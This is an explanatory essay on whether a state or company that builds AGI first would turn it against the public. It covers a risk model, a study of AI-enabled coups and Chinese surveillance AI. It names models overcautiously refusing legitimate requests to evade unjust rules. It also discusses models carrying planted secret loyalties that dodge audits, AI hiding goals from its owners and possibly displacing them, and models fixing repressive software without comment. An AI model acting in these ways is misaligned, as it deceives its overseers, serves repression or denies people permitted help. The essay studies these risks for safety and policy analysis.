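# Would AGI built by a state or a corporation be used against the public, and is that a reason to build it first?

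## The argument for building AGI first, and what it assumes

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do all or nearly all cognitive work at least as well as the most competent humans, and can pursue long tasks on its own. Several companies are trying to build it, and some politicians want their country to have it before any other. One reason they give is that someone will build AGI anyway, and people with bad intentions could use it to rule everyone else, so people with better intentions should build it first. Sam Altman made this argument about Google in emails in 2015, before OpenAI was founded, and American officials and executives now make it about China.

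The argument for building AGI first is moral as well as strategic. In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) distinguish two reasons a state might race. To race here means to hurry mainly to arrive before others, giving up some caution to do so. Racing might serve the state's own interest, or the world might be much better off if that state won. Only the second reason answers a member of the public who asks why anyone should build AGI at all.

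### Terms, and where AI stands

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in almost every field. In his 2024 essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio thinks it could follow AGI within months, because a company with one AI as good as its best AI researchers could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. The resulting lead might become a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it would be large enough for the company to dominate everyone else.

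An AI system is aligned if it does what its developers or users intend, whether or not their intentions are good. An aligned system controlled by a secret police does what the secret police want. Loss of control is the opposite failure, in which AI systems act against the intentions of everyone, including their makers, and nobody can correct them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control more broadly. According to a summary by ASIS, an association of security professionals, the report's definition includes even a single system operating beyond anyone's control, whether regaining control is impossible or only expensive.

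By some accounts AGI is already here. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it called the likely onset of AGI, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Franzen's *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (2026) quotes both the remark and OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Both standards are lower than matching the most competent humans in nearly everything. The researchers Musser interviewed that month for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* disagreed about whether and when AGI had arrived. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google dates it to the first large language models. Ben Goertzel, an early advocate of AGI research, finds that Astra only does things he could do himself, but faster.

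Frontier developers are the companies or state projects that train the most capable models of their time, and the leading ones are currently American companies. In mid-November, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, with Google's best Gemini model close behind. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used a different test and put GPT-6.2 Astra first, so the order depends on what is measured. Open-weight models, whose makers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run and change them, rank below these. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates that on 3 December the best of them, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the proprietary frontier, and Amazon's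 Ergo was 177 days behind.

If GPT-6 Astra was AGI in the charter's sense, building it first gave OpenAI no decisive strategic advantage. Within about ten weeks, a competitor's model was ahead of OpenAI's newest one. The argument for building AGI first has to be about stronger systems than these, or about a lead that widens much faster.

### The five premises

People who make the argument seldom write it out in full. It takes five premises to reach the conclusion:

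1. Someone will build AGI whether or not we abstain.
2. The likely builders would use it against the public.
3. We would not.
4. Building it ourselves makes it likelier that we hold it first.
5. Racing adds less danger than the misuse it averts.

Even people who want to slow AI down accept much of premise 1. Bengio grants that researchers may already have found most of the scientific principles that AGI requires. But the argument works only if a dangerous rival would be about as likely to build AGI whether or not we compete, which is a stronger claim than that someone will build it eventually. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum deny the stronger claim. They argue that no actor is guaranteed to race, and that a state that holds back makes its rivals less likely to race because they have less reason to fear its domination. Such a state also keeps other tools, including deterrence and agreements.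 They decline to say what a state should do if it were certain that its opponent would race no matter what. Many supporters of building first believe they are more or less in that situation, so much of the disagreement is factual.

Premises 2 and 3 compare the rival's character with our own, and any competitor can judge that comparison in its own favour. Bengio believes that democratic institutions protect human rights much better than autocratic ones. He also observes that the Chinese government fears what the United States might do with advanced AI and is therefore speeding up its own research.

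Good intentions may not be enough either. *AGI deployment as an act of aggression*, a 2023 essay, describes a series of possible builders, including an authoritarian state, a corporation whose rules centre on its profit, an ideologue sure of one set of values, and a well-meaning person who wants everyone to be free but has blind spots. The only clear success is the final case, in which a well-meaning builder gets the rules right for nearly everyone. The essay also raises a suspicion, not worked out formally, that "obey Dave" is easier to build into a machine than subtle values, which would favour the worst builders. Another objection is the lack of consent. If a stranger drugged a short-sighted person in an alley and corrected their eyesight, the patient would have a grievance even if the surgery went well.

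The fourth premise is in doubt because building AGI first doesn't guarantee keeping the lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that AI companies reach perhaps the second or third level on a five-level security scale, where the fifth would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. A rival who can steal a model's parameters, or train a copy on its answers, doesn't need to build AGI first. The well-intentioned builder has then done the expensive part of the rival's work, sooner than the rival could have. They also doubt that any single step ahead is enough to dominate. That may take a lead of many steps, which is hard to keep.

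The last premise is about how hurrying affects safety. If racing doubles the speed of development, critics argue, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI and use it for safety work before a stronger one replaces it. Tests also lose value, since finding that a model is dangerous helps little if competition keeps the developer from stopping. Supporters of racing reply that alignment research advances by studying strong systems, and increasingly by using them as researchers, so slowing the frontier would slow safety as well. This reply has some force for the technical problem, but much less for legislation and treaties, which do not get faster as models improve and which have to provide most of the restraint on whoever ends up holding an AGI that obeys.

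### Who "we" are

The five premises look different depending on who is speaking.

When "we" means a democratic state, the rival is usually an authoritarian one. Premise 2 is most plausible in this case, because authoritarian states already repress their citizens. The argument then depends mainly on premise 3. A state has police, an army and the power to tax, so premise 3 holds only if elections and courts continue to restrain a government that has AGI. Bengio's worry that governments might use AGI to oppress their people extends to democracies. Racing is also most dangerous between states. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect a state that is falling behind to consider sabotage, or even missile strikes on data centres, before it accepts subjection.

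A public-spirited company has no army, and its rivals are less careful companies as well as foreign governments. The weak point in its case for building AGI first is that the "we" in premise 3 may come to mean different people. The founders' intentions matter only while the founders are in charge, and a company has to repay its investors and obey its government. Bengio cites the fossil fuel industry and the makers of the drug thalidomide as examples of how firms can profit from risks that other people bear.

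A third group would rather that nobody held AGI alone. For them, "we" means everyone, and the plan is to spread the technology so widely that no owner can dominate. Premise 3 then becomes the claim that good people outnumber bad ones, so the good AIs would defeat the bad ones. Bengio objects that an owner's goodwill does not guarantee that the owner's AI will behave well, and that a majority of good AIs is no protection where attack is easier than defence. For example, someone could develop a pathogen in secret and release it all at once, while the defenders would still have to look for a cure. In a milder, commercial version of the idea, a reader replying to *AGI deployment as an act of aggression* argued that if Google built an AGI that did only what Google wanted, someone else could sell one that did what the customer wanted, and customers would buy that one. Whether customers would have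 that choice depends on how fast the leading developer pulls ahead.

### What use against the public would look like

AI is used against the public when those who control it use it to repress, coerce, manipulate or dispossess people who have no say in how it is used. This can take at least five forms, some of which already exist in weaker versions.

Surveillance and repression are the most familiar ways to use AGI against the public. Bengio writes that autocratic governments already use internet monitoring and face recognition to control dissent. A shortage of labour has always limited these governments, because somebody has to watch the cameras and read the letters. AGI would supply that labour in any quantity.

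The same reasoning applies to armed force. According to *AGI deployment as an act of aggression*, a country with only human-level AGI might field an almost entirely robotic army and might shield itself from nuclear attack. That alarms other countries. The country's own citizens have a separate reason for alarm, because machines aligned to their commander would not refuse to fire on a crowd, as human soldiers sometimes do.

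An AGI's owner could manipulate voters or customers without violence and without their noticing. Bengio cites a Swiss study in which GPT-4, a 2023 model, was more persuasive than ordinary humans when it had personal information about the people it was trying to persuade. He asks what a system could do after training on millions of such conversations.

Economic dispossession goes beyond unemployment. Workers displaced by earlier machines moved to other tasks, but AGI by definition leaves hardly any cognitive tasks to move to. The 2023 essay suggests that the best thing workers might still have to offer is physical labor that costs less than a robot. People in that position cannot strike effectively, and a government that gets its revenue from machines needs their consent less.

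When a company holds AGI, the most important danger is that it captures the state. Bengio fears that corporations could use AGI to co-opt their governments, which would let a private owner use police powers and public money. A faction within a government could also capture the state by taking control of the systems that the rest of the government depends on.

All five work only if the AI does what its owner says. Progress on alignment therefore reduces the danger of losing control of the AI, but not the danger of misuse. It may even increase that danger, because ambitious people would have a tool they can trust.

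### Comparing the risks

A small piece of arithmetic shows how the premises fit together. Let a1 be the chance of loss of control if we race, and a0 the chance if we abstain. Let r1 and r0 be the chances that the rival gets AGI first in each case. Let h be the chance of grave misuse if the rival holds AGI, and u the chance if we do. Building first is the less risky choice only if

a1 + (1 − a1)[r1·h + (1 − r1)·u] < a0 + (1 − a0)·r0·h

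On the left side, either everyone loses control, or control holds and one of the two contestants may misuse its AGI. The right side has no u because we have no AGI to misuse, and with probability 1 − r0 the rival has none either. Premise 1 is that r0 is close to 1, premise 2 that h is high, premise 3 that u is low, premise 4 that r1 is well below r0, and premise 5 that a1 exceeds a0 by too little to matter.

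This example uses a1 = 0.15, a0 = 0.10, r1 = 0.4, h = 0.3 and u = 0.1. If we race and control holds, the chance of grave misuse is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.18, so the total risk of racing is 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.18 = 0.303. If we abstain and the rival very probably goes ahead, with r0 = 0.9, the total risk is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.343, and racing is safer. With r0 = 0.6, the risk of abstaining falls to 0.262, and abstaining is safer. The two risks are equal when r0 is about 0.75.

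Nobody has measured any of these quantities, and the numbers only illustrate how much depends on premise 1. Even if a builder's skill and good intentions stay the same, whether building first is prudent or reckless depends on r0, which describes somebody else's behaviour. Changing the other premises can also overturn the result. The table shows this by starting from the case with r0 = 0.9 and changing one number at a time.

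| Change | Risk if we race | Risk if we abstain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.303 | 0.343 |
| The rival is less likely to go ahead (r0 = 0.6) | 0.303 | 0.262 |
| We are no more trustworthy than the rival (u = 0.3) | 0.405 | 0.343 |
| Racing does less to put us ahead (r1 = 0.7) | 0.354 | 0.343 |
| Racing is more dangerous (a1 = 0.25) | 0.385 | 0.343 |

The result in the trustworthiness row holds more generally. If u equals h, racing is riskier for every value of r0, as long as it adds any danger of losing control.

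Two simplifications make racing look better than it should. The example keeps a0 fixed, although a rival who slows down because we did would presumably also be less likely to lose control. It also treats loss of control and grave misuse as equally bad, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that human extinction may be much worse than an adversary's domination, which people could at least survive. If loss of control counts as twice as bad as misuse, racing comes out slightly worse than abstaining (0.453 against 0.443), even with r0 at 0.9. Another simplification favours abstaining, because the formula leaves out AGI's benefits, such as cures for diseases. Someone who expects large benefits will accept more risk to have them sooner.

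## A scenario study: how AI could let a few people seize power

Whether the holder of an AGI would misuse it depends on opportunity as well as character. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by the AI strategy institute Forethought in April 2025, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar ask what would stop a leader who wanted to seize power. They make no claim about how many leaders would want to. They conclude that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, take over an established democracy.

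There are two main kinds of coup. In a military coup, officers use troops to force out the government. In an executive coup, a head of state who came to power lawfully removes the checks on their power one by one, until the courts and legislature can no longer restrain them. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, very few of them in robust democracies.

Davidson and colleagues consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking, along with robots that can replace soldiers and manual workers. No existing system does all of this. The study is about possible future systems, and its scenarios are fictional.

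### The people a ruler needs

Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. In 1973 the US attorney general and his deputy left office rather than carry out President Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Soldiers often refuse to take part in coups. In episode 46 of AXRP, a podcast on AI risk hosted by Daniel Filan, Davidson recalls a military regime in Ghana that handed power back because so much of society was dissatisfied with it and the country could not function without those people's cooperation.

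An AI workforce has only the scruples it was trained to have. If it is perfectly obedient, whoever gives the orders gains the power that soldiers, officials and workers used to share. After a coup, the new ruler could even use AI to replace the allies who helped, which no dictator has been able to risk. Perfectly obedient AGI therefore concentrates power even if nobody built it for that purpose.

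Davidson and colleagues also estimate how large such a workforce could be. By 2030 the largest AI company might have enough chips for about 10²³ operations per second, while estimates for a human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI used computing power as efficiently as a brain, the company could run between one million and ten billion AI workers, day and night. They find the upper end more plausible.

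A plotter would not need to control the whole army. Davidson relies on the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who argues in *Seizing Power* that soldiers mostly want to avoid fighting each other and so side with whoever they expect to win. A minority can succeed if the majority stays passive. Davidson thinks the same would hold for machines, and that a tenth of them could be enough if the rest did nothing in a constitutional crisis.

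### AI that obeys one leader

Heads of state and senior officers could openly replace people with AI that obeys them. In one of the study's scenarios, the armed forces rush to buy robot soldiers as tension with a rival power rises. Nobody has to be planning a coup at this point. The head of state insists that the robots must obey their commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without specifying which takes priority when the two conflict, so in some situations the robots will carry out an illegal order.

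Leaders have ordinary reasons to want loyal AI, since it gets their policies carried out. It is also hard to write down what the AI should do instead of simply obeying them, because leaders have legitimate authority, laws conflict, and in a constitutional crisis people dispute who is entitled to give orders. Davidson thinks a robot army that obeyed only the president would violate the spirit of the US Constitution, but he isn't confident that the text forbids it, because its drafters never considered robots.

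Loyal AI could also change a government gradually. It would extend the kind of surveillance that Chinese police already carry out with face recognition, and it would let a state use legal powers it now lacks the staff to use, for instance by prosecuting opponents selectively. Davidson and colleagues compare a state that could live on taxes from AI companies to oil states, which are often less accountable than states that have to tax their citizens.

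### Loyalties that developers hide

Company leaders have no comparable authority over an army or a civil service, but they build the AI that these institutions will use. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines a secret loyalty as an undisclosed disposition to advance a particular actor's interests, which someone has deliberately given a model. The model appears to serve the institution that uses it. An official, a senior employee or a foreign government might try to plant such a loyalty, but Davidson and colleagues consider executives of leading AI projects the most likely to succeed.

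At present, an executive who wanted to make an AI secretly loyal to himself would need the help of many engineers, any of whom might reveal the plan. That protection disappears if AI does the engineering. One compromised generation of AI could then pass its loyalty on to the next, until an army or a ministry installed one of its successors. Outside auditors might miss the hidden loyalty if their AI were weaker than the company's, or if they had too little access to its training data.

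Researchers have since begun to test how well audits work. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained small open-weight models to favour a particular politician, but only under narrow conditions. Auditors who could only question the models mostly failed to tell them from normal ones, and did somewhat better when they knew whom the loyalty served. Checks of the training data found the planted examples. Because the models were small and the loyalty was crude, the result is weak evidence on whether anyone could corrupt a frontier model unnoticed, but it supports the demand for audits with inside access. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, argue that public scrutiny and market pressure may deal with loyalties that a developer admits to, but that hidden ones require technical defences.

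### Exclusive access to the strongest AI

A few people might also keep the most capable AI for themselves. Few organisations can afford to develop frontier AI, and a government might merge those into one. Once AI does AI research better than people, the leading project could pull far ahead. Inside that project, a chief executive or a minister could restrict the best models to a handful of users, citing security. Those users would have better strategic advice, propaganda and hacking tools than anyone trying to stop them. They could also use the AI to work out how to get AI systems loyal to them adopted, or how to hide that loyalty from auditors.

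This bears on premise 4 of the argument for building AGI first. The plan needs a long lead, but a long lead also gives the winner's leaders exclusive access. So the better the plan works against the rival, the more the public has to rely on whoever runs the winning project.

### The company leader's coup

The study's fictional company automates its AI research, which speeds up progress. Its AI learns to do other cognitive work and then physical work. The company replaces all its employees, makes years' worth of inventions in months, and raises trillions of dollars to build factories and general-purpose robots. The government, worried about monopoly, tries to break the company up. The chief executive orders the robots to build armed drones, uses them against key military and government officials, and announces a takeover as acting head of state.

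In today's economy, thousands of engineers and factory workers would have to go along with such a plan, and any of them could expose it. The scenario depends on all of them being gone before the chief executive asks for anything criminal. It also requires robots that can run an industrial base without people, a lead that no competitor can match, and a government that acts too late. In his AXRP interview, Davidson says a seizure of power outside the existing armed forces relies on the more "sci-fi-esque" claims about superintelligence.

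The chief executive may not have set out to seize power. According to Davidson and colleagues, the likeliest plotters want much less than total power at first. Some might act out of ideology, or because they believe that leaving power to others would lead to a global catastrophe or extreme misuse of AI. This last belief resembles the argument for building AGI first, and someone who built AGI to keep it from tyrants may later use similar reasoning to justify keeping control of it.

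### Safeguards

The proposed rules would cover what AI may do and who may command it. AI should follow the law and refuse to help anyone build a secret loyalty into an AI system or bypass a developer's security. No single person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup, so orders should pass through several officers or need several approvals. AI used by the government should not serve a political party's interests. Developers can write such rules into their contracts with governments and into their model specifications, which describe how a model should behave. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 was an early test of whether a supplier can hold a government to such terms.

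Audits would look for hidden loyalties. The auditors, ideally independent of the developer, would need access to the model's internals, its training data and the code that produced it. The company's security has to work against its most senior people, because they are the main suspects. Separate teams should therefore control different stages of development, even after AI could do all the work.

Armed forces should also buy AI from several independent projects, so that one corrupted supplier would not be enough for a coup. Davidson suggests that one company's model could control a robot while another company's model could shut the robot down. Different suppliers' models could also audit each other. He argues that today's arms manufacturers do not stage coups partly because there are several of them and partly because soldiers have to operate the weapons. AI could remove both obstacles, but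 governments can preserve the first by buying from several suppliers.

Shared access is the hardest safeguard to get right, since the strongest AI could also help terrorists or hostile states. Davidson and colleagues would make strategic and general intellectual abilities public where possible, give hacking abilities first to the people who defend critical systems, and restrict military abilities while having several government bodies oversee them. They also advise against merging national AI development into one project unless other dangers require it. A merger might slow the race and improve security against theft, but it would leave nobody able to check the project's work. Davidson adds on the AXRP podcast that a carefully designed central project could still be safer than the present lack of constraints, and that several regulated projects would probably be safer than either.

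A leader bent on seizing power could try to abolish these safeguards, but the study argues that a government can't rewrite a supplier's contract alone, and that other powerful people would resist losing their oversight. According to the study, many potential plotters would probably act only if an easy chance came up. In that case, the safeguards would prevent many attempts even if they couldn't stop a determined plotter.

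### Objections and replies

Filan, the interviewer, asks why other people would not use their own AI to stop a coup. Davidson answers that they may not have equally good AI, or may have no lawful way to use it. If the government owns the robots and chooses their software, a rival company's model could give the legislature excellent advice but could not control the robots. His reply is strong for an executive coup, but a company leader would also need a large technical lead, and the leading developers' models have recently been only weeks apart.

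Armed forces may adopt AI slowly and carefully. The study expects them to be cautious, but also expects competition between states to weaken that caution. Davidson himself raises a harder problem for plotters in a company. A real automated army would combine hundreds of different systems in complicated ways, rather than use copies of one robot. It might be impossible to build them all so that one group secretly kept control, especially since military reviewers already watch for Chinese infiltration. He considers this a real reason for hope, but only about company coups, because a head of state can demand loyalty openly.

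Davidson accepts that institutions in rich democracies have a good record against military coups, but says their record against gradual executive takeovers is worse. He cites Venezuela, which was a healthy democracy for decades but had become authoritarian by 2020, and the weakening of checks and balances in Hungary. He thinks countries that are already autocratic, such as China and Russia, are at very large risk because their rulers have completed half the process. Supporters of building AGI first can fairly take this as evidence for premise 2. Davidson also expects a democratic America with AGI to treat other countries better than an American dictator would, because many groups would share power and its companies would compete to sell AI abroad.

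Another objection is that a person who relies on AI to seize power may be handing that power to the AI. An AI that can hide its loyalty to a chief executive from auditors might also be hiding other goals from the chief executive. Filan hopes this would deter a rational plotter with a comfortable life to lose. Davidson doubts it, because the company could have better tests than the auditors, and because he expects people to be able to train AI to deceive auditors before AI can work out how to do so on its own. He concedes that a plotter would have to push the AI into powerful institutions faster than planned, and that fear of losing control might prevent that. If the plotter goes ahead and is wrong about the AI, the coup may still succeed, and the AI may then displace the new ruler.

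Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10%, a figure he called "very made up". He thinks it likely that a few companies will develop superintelligence and that their leaders will want somewhat more influence, as Elon Musk did when he changed the instructions of the chatbot Grok. He gives about a 40% chance that someone then decides to do something egregious, and about 40% that it works. Multiplying these gives 16%, and he said the company and government routes should perhaps be added together. The estimate isn't a measurement, but it shows which steps he finds doubtful. It concerns a country that many supporters of racing count as the well-intentioned builder, so it belongs to *u* in the earlier inequality, not to *h*.

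### Whether models refuse

If AI removes people's ability to refuse, developers could try to build some of that ability into the AI, and their published rules are a start. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) reports that under Anthropic's constitution, Claude models should not help concentrate power illegitimately, and that under OpenAI's Model Spec, its models should not help erode civic participation.

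In March 2026, Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* examined whether models behave this way. It tested five frontier models on 138 scenarios drawn from the methods of historical authoritarians. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, such as one to build a system that identifies protest organisers by their faces. Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most, Grok 4 about half, and DeepSeek V3.2 just over a fifth. Nearly all of this resistance disappeared when Hall asked for a routine change to software whose code made its repressive purpose clear. GPT-5.4, for instance, fixed a bug in a social credit database without comment. An official automating repression would mostly need a series of small tasks like this.

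Developers can improve such results. Free Systems, Hall's newsletter, reports that Anthropic now trains and evaluates Claude with the test, under the name "Undermining liberal democracy", and that Claude Opus 4.8 did better than its predecessors. In a later run with 20 models, Claude Fable 5 refused 91% of requests and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused none, according to Live in the Future's *The Alignment Tax*. Hall wants to keep new scenarios secret because training on a test makes its scores less informative.

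*PowerBench* covers more ordinary ambitions, such as taking a position or a licence from someone else. The 24 models it tested refused 23.6% of requests to take power from another party. They refused 13.8% when the loser was an individual and 41.3% when it was a whole society, so models seem to respond to how many people would lose. None of the requests mentioned illegal means, and refusing many of them would have been unreasonable, so we can't tell from these figures how the models would respond to a coup.

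Refusal can also protect the wrong side. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026, Philosophy of Computing) tested 18 models on 1,290 requests for help in evading unjust or absurd rules, including rules imposed by illegitimate authorities, and reports that the models overwhelmingly declined. A model with this habit would hinder a plotter who was breaking the law, but once the plotter controlled the legislature, it would hinder the resistance. In discussing AI that is loyal to the law, Filan similarly points out that the United States exists because some British subjects broke the law. Davidson agrees that a government that automates its army decides in advance which side the army will take in a constitutional crisis, even if nobody has thought about it.

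Some people don't want models to make such judgements. In Hall's account, they argue that the same request can serve legitimate administration or repression, that the model often can't tell which, and that private companies should not dictate to an elected government through their products. Hall thinks both sides are partly right, and that models should learn to recognise what they are building while democratic institutions decide what should follow.

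All these tests use the public versions of the models. A chief executive or a powerful official may be able to get a version without the restrictions, and Hall expects that such people will always find a way around the restrictions. Refusal training therefore protects the public less well against the people Davidson and colleagues worry about most than against people who have no control over the training.

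### What would confirm or weaken the argument

The absence of AI-enabled coups so far is weak evidence against the study's argument, because the systems that would make them possible are not in place. The conditions for a coup can be observed long before one happens. The argument would gain support if a government bought autonomous weapons that one office could control without a second approval, or if a developer replaced most of the people who build and check its models while giving outsiders less access. A growing gap between the models a company's leaders use and those available to everyone else would also support it.

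The argument would be weaker if armed forces insisted on using several suppliers and dividing command, and kept to this during a crisis. It would also be weaker if independent auditors could reliably find loyalties that other researchers had planted in frontier-sized models. Continued close competition between developers would make a coup by a company less likely, but would do little to stop a president who can buy from all of them.

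## Facial recognition and protest in China

A state can use AI against its public without AGI or a coup. Chinese police forces have bought large quantities of facial recognition technology since the 2010s, and government records list enough of the purchases for economists to study them. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues measured whether local unrest leads police to buy more of the technology, whether it then reduces unrest, and how the contracts affect the firms that win them.

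### Unrest and police purchases

To measure unrest, Beraja and colleagues used GDELT, a database that extracts events automatically from news reports around the world. They obtained 9,267 events in China between 2014 and 2020. Only about a quarter were protests. The others were demands, such as calls for a change of leadership, and threats, such as threats to boycott.

To measure purchases, "AI-tocracy" matches the suppliers in almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 to a list of 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms. Public-security agencies, mainly the police, awarded these firms 28,023 contracts. In one contract from August 2018, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

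The basic analysis tracks each prefecture, an administrative area below the province, from quarter to quarter and removes changes that affected the whole country at once. One standard deviation more unrest in a quarter (about 18 events) was followed by about 0.20 standard deviations more AI procurement in the next (0.7 contracts). Purchases rose only slightly before unrest, jumped in the quarter after it and then fell back, which is consistent with police reacting to events.

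Unrest and purchases might still have a common cause, such as a booming economy that could bring a prefecture both more disputes and more money for technology. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather as a source of unrest unrelated to policing. On a day when people are protesting elsewhere in China, thunder or heavy rain can affect whether anyone gathers in a particular prefecture. The researchers used a statistical procedure to select the most predictive combinations from 18 weather variables and the presence of unrest elsewhere. They found that an increase of one standard deviation in the unrest predicted by these combinations led to an increase of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations in procurement.

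This method assumes that weather influences police purchases only through unrest. Storms can also reduce incomes and tax revenue, but controlling for local income and revenue barely changed the result. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The procedure splits the data at random, and the median estimate over 100 splits was 0.241, well below the headline figures and close to the simpler comparison's result.

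### Whether the technology reduced unrest

Police buy AI where they expect trouble, so a direct comparison could make the technology look useless even if it worked. Beraja and colleagues asked instead whether the same trigger caused less unrest where police already held more AI. The trigger was again the weather. In simplified form, their equation is

unrest = b1·AI + b2·weather + b3·(weather × AI)

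Here "AI" is the police's stock of facial-recognition contracts by the previous quarter, and "weather" is the amount of unrest that the weather predicts. AI, weather and unrest are all measured in standard deviations. The estimates are about 0.92 for b2 and −0.23 for b3. When the police have an average stock of AI, weather one standard deviation more favourable to unrest raises unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. When they have one standard deviation more AI, the same weather raises it by only 0.69, about a quarter less.

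The estimate is imprecise. In the basic version, the 95% confidence interval runs from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. Controlling for population makes the estimated reduction somewhat larger and clearer.

Beraja and colleagues report that a one-standard-deviation increase in police purchases of AI and high-resolution cameras together halved the effect of weather on unrest. Cameras alone did not reduce it. However, the same estimates show more unrest in average weather where police had more of both, perhaps because police invest where unrest is growing. The study is therefore better evidence that AI weakens the effect of a trigger such as weather than that it reduces total unrest.

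AI bought by public hospitals, schools and banks had an effect about a fifth as large as the main effect, and statistically indistinguishable from zero. It should have had a similar effect if the result arose because richer or better-run prefectures buy more AI and also have calmer residents. Past unrest, police hiring and the career incentives of local politicians did not explain the pattern either. These checks don't make the purchases random, but they rule out several obvious alternative explanations.

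The contracts don't show how the police used what they bought. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reports that after the 2022 protests against Covid lockdowns, police traced even protesters who had covered their faces and never dealt with an officer, visited them at home and warned them not to protest again. People who expect such a visit may stay away next time, so surveillance can reduce unrest without many arrests.

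Buying AI also led police departments to hire fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. This is a modest, early version of the danger described in the study of AI-enabled coups, in which rulers depend on fewer people who could refuse an order, though these systems still needed officers to act on what they found.

### What repression did for the suppliers

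Beraja and colleagues found that government purchases of AI to control protest benefited the firms that supplied it rather than distorting the industry. Firms whose first police contract came just after a quarter of above-median local unrest produced about ten more software products within two years, an increase of 48.6%. Around five of the extra products were for commercial customers. The firms also became more likely to export, by 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points, compared with firms whose first contract came from another kind of agency in a place with as much unrest.

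One likely reason is that police contracts give a firm access to large quantities of street video and other records, and it can use what it learns from them in products for shops or banks. Most of the new products were minor inventions. Even so, repression and innovation supported each other, which gives the Chinese state a reason to develop surveillance AI whether or not any other country does. Premise 1 looks sound, at least for that kind of AI.

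The study covers narrow AI of the 2010s, which could match a face to a name but could not read a suspect's messages or plan an investigation. Its main analysis also leaves out much of the harshest surveillance, because it excludes contracts signed by provincial and central governments. In Xinjiang, where the state has targeted the Uyghur minority, the provincial government signed almost 40% of the police AI contracts. News reports miss some unrest, and censors may hide more, although the results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in how sensitive they are. Beraja and colleagues conclude that AI supplies part of the state's power to coerce, but they don't believe that China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

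### Language models in policing and censorship

After a system identifies a face, somebody still has to combine the match with other records and decide what to do, and Chinese agencies now want language models to help with that. Hangzhou announced in February 2025 that its "City Brain", which brings together data from across the city, had added the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. That month, a county police bureau in Gansu described a platform with DeepSeek that analyses suspects' movements and helps decide where to send officers. A town in Shanghai had earlier ordered software that would detect gathering crowds and raise an alarm, without specifying which crowds would count.

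According to Ryan and colleagues, AI has also entered the later stages of criminal justice. Prosecutors in Shanghai use a system that reviews evidence and recommends sentences. A prosecutor who wants to drop a case that the system recommends prosecuting has to explain why and fill in an approval form. Researchers with inside access to a related system found that defendants learned what it recommended, but not what data it used or how accurate it was. The software didn't create the imbalance in Chinese courts, which convicted 99.7% of defendants in 2024, but it adds work for prosecutors who want to be lenient.

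It is hard to establish how well any of this works. Ryan and colleagues warn that vendors and officials both have reasons to exaggerate, and they describe generative AI in city surveillance as still at an early stage. *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* (Zhang, 2026) reports on cameras at a police equipment fair in Beijing in June 2026 whose makers claim they can measure a suspect's vital signs and even core motivation. A buyer who believes such a claim could do harm even if it is false. In Xinjiang, an earlier system wrongly marked some people as high-risk, and police had orders to follow it without question.

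The evidence is firmer on censorship, because companies advertise the tools and outsiders can test the models. Chinese law makes online platforms responsible for what their users post. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance have built AI systems that detect and remove banned material, and they compete to sell them to smaller companies. Censorship still requires human judgment. Ryan and colleagues reviewed more than 100 job advertisements for censors and found employers asking for "political acumen", because machines often miss satire and coded language and can't easily keep up with the party's changing limits. The researchers expect better models to reduce the need for human censors.

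A law on ethnic unity that took effect in 2026 forbids parents to teach their children ideas "not conducive to" that unity, even at home. Lopez and Ottinger (2026) argue in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* that only AI could supply the labour for enforcement on this scale. The state is also paying for language models in Uyghur, Tibetan and other minority languages, explicitly to monitor what people say in those languages. Commercial developers had little reason to build these models because the markets are small.

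China also censors chatbots. A national standard issued in 2025 requires developers to test their models on at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, many of them political, and to discard any source of training data if more than 5% of its material is "illegal or undesirable". Pan and Xu put 145 political questions to Chinese and foreign models in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. The Chinese models refused to answer 30 to 60% of the time and the Western ones at most 3%, according to the summary in CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. The gap narrowed on less sensitive questions, so weaker technology can't fully explain it. Pan and Xu wrote the questions in 2023, and newer models may behave differently.

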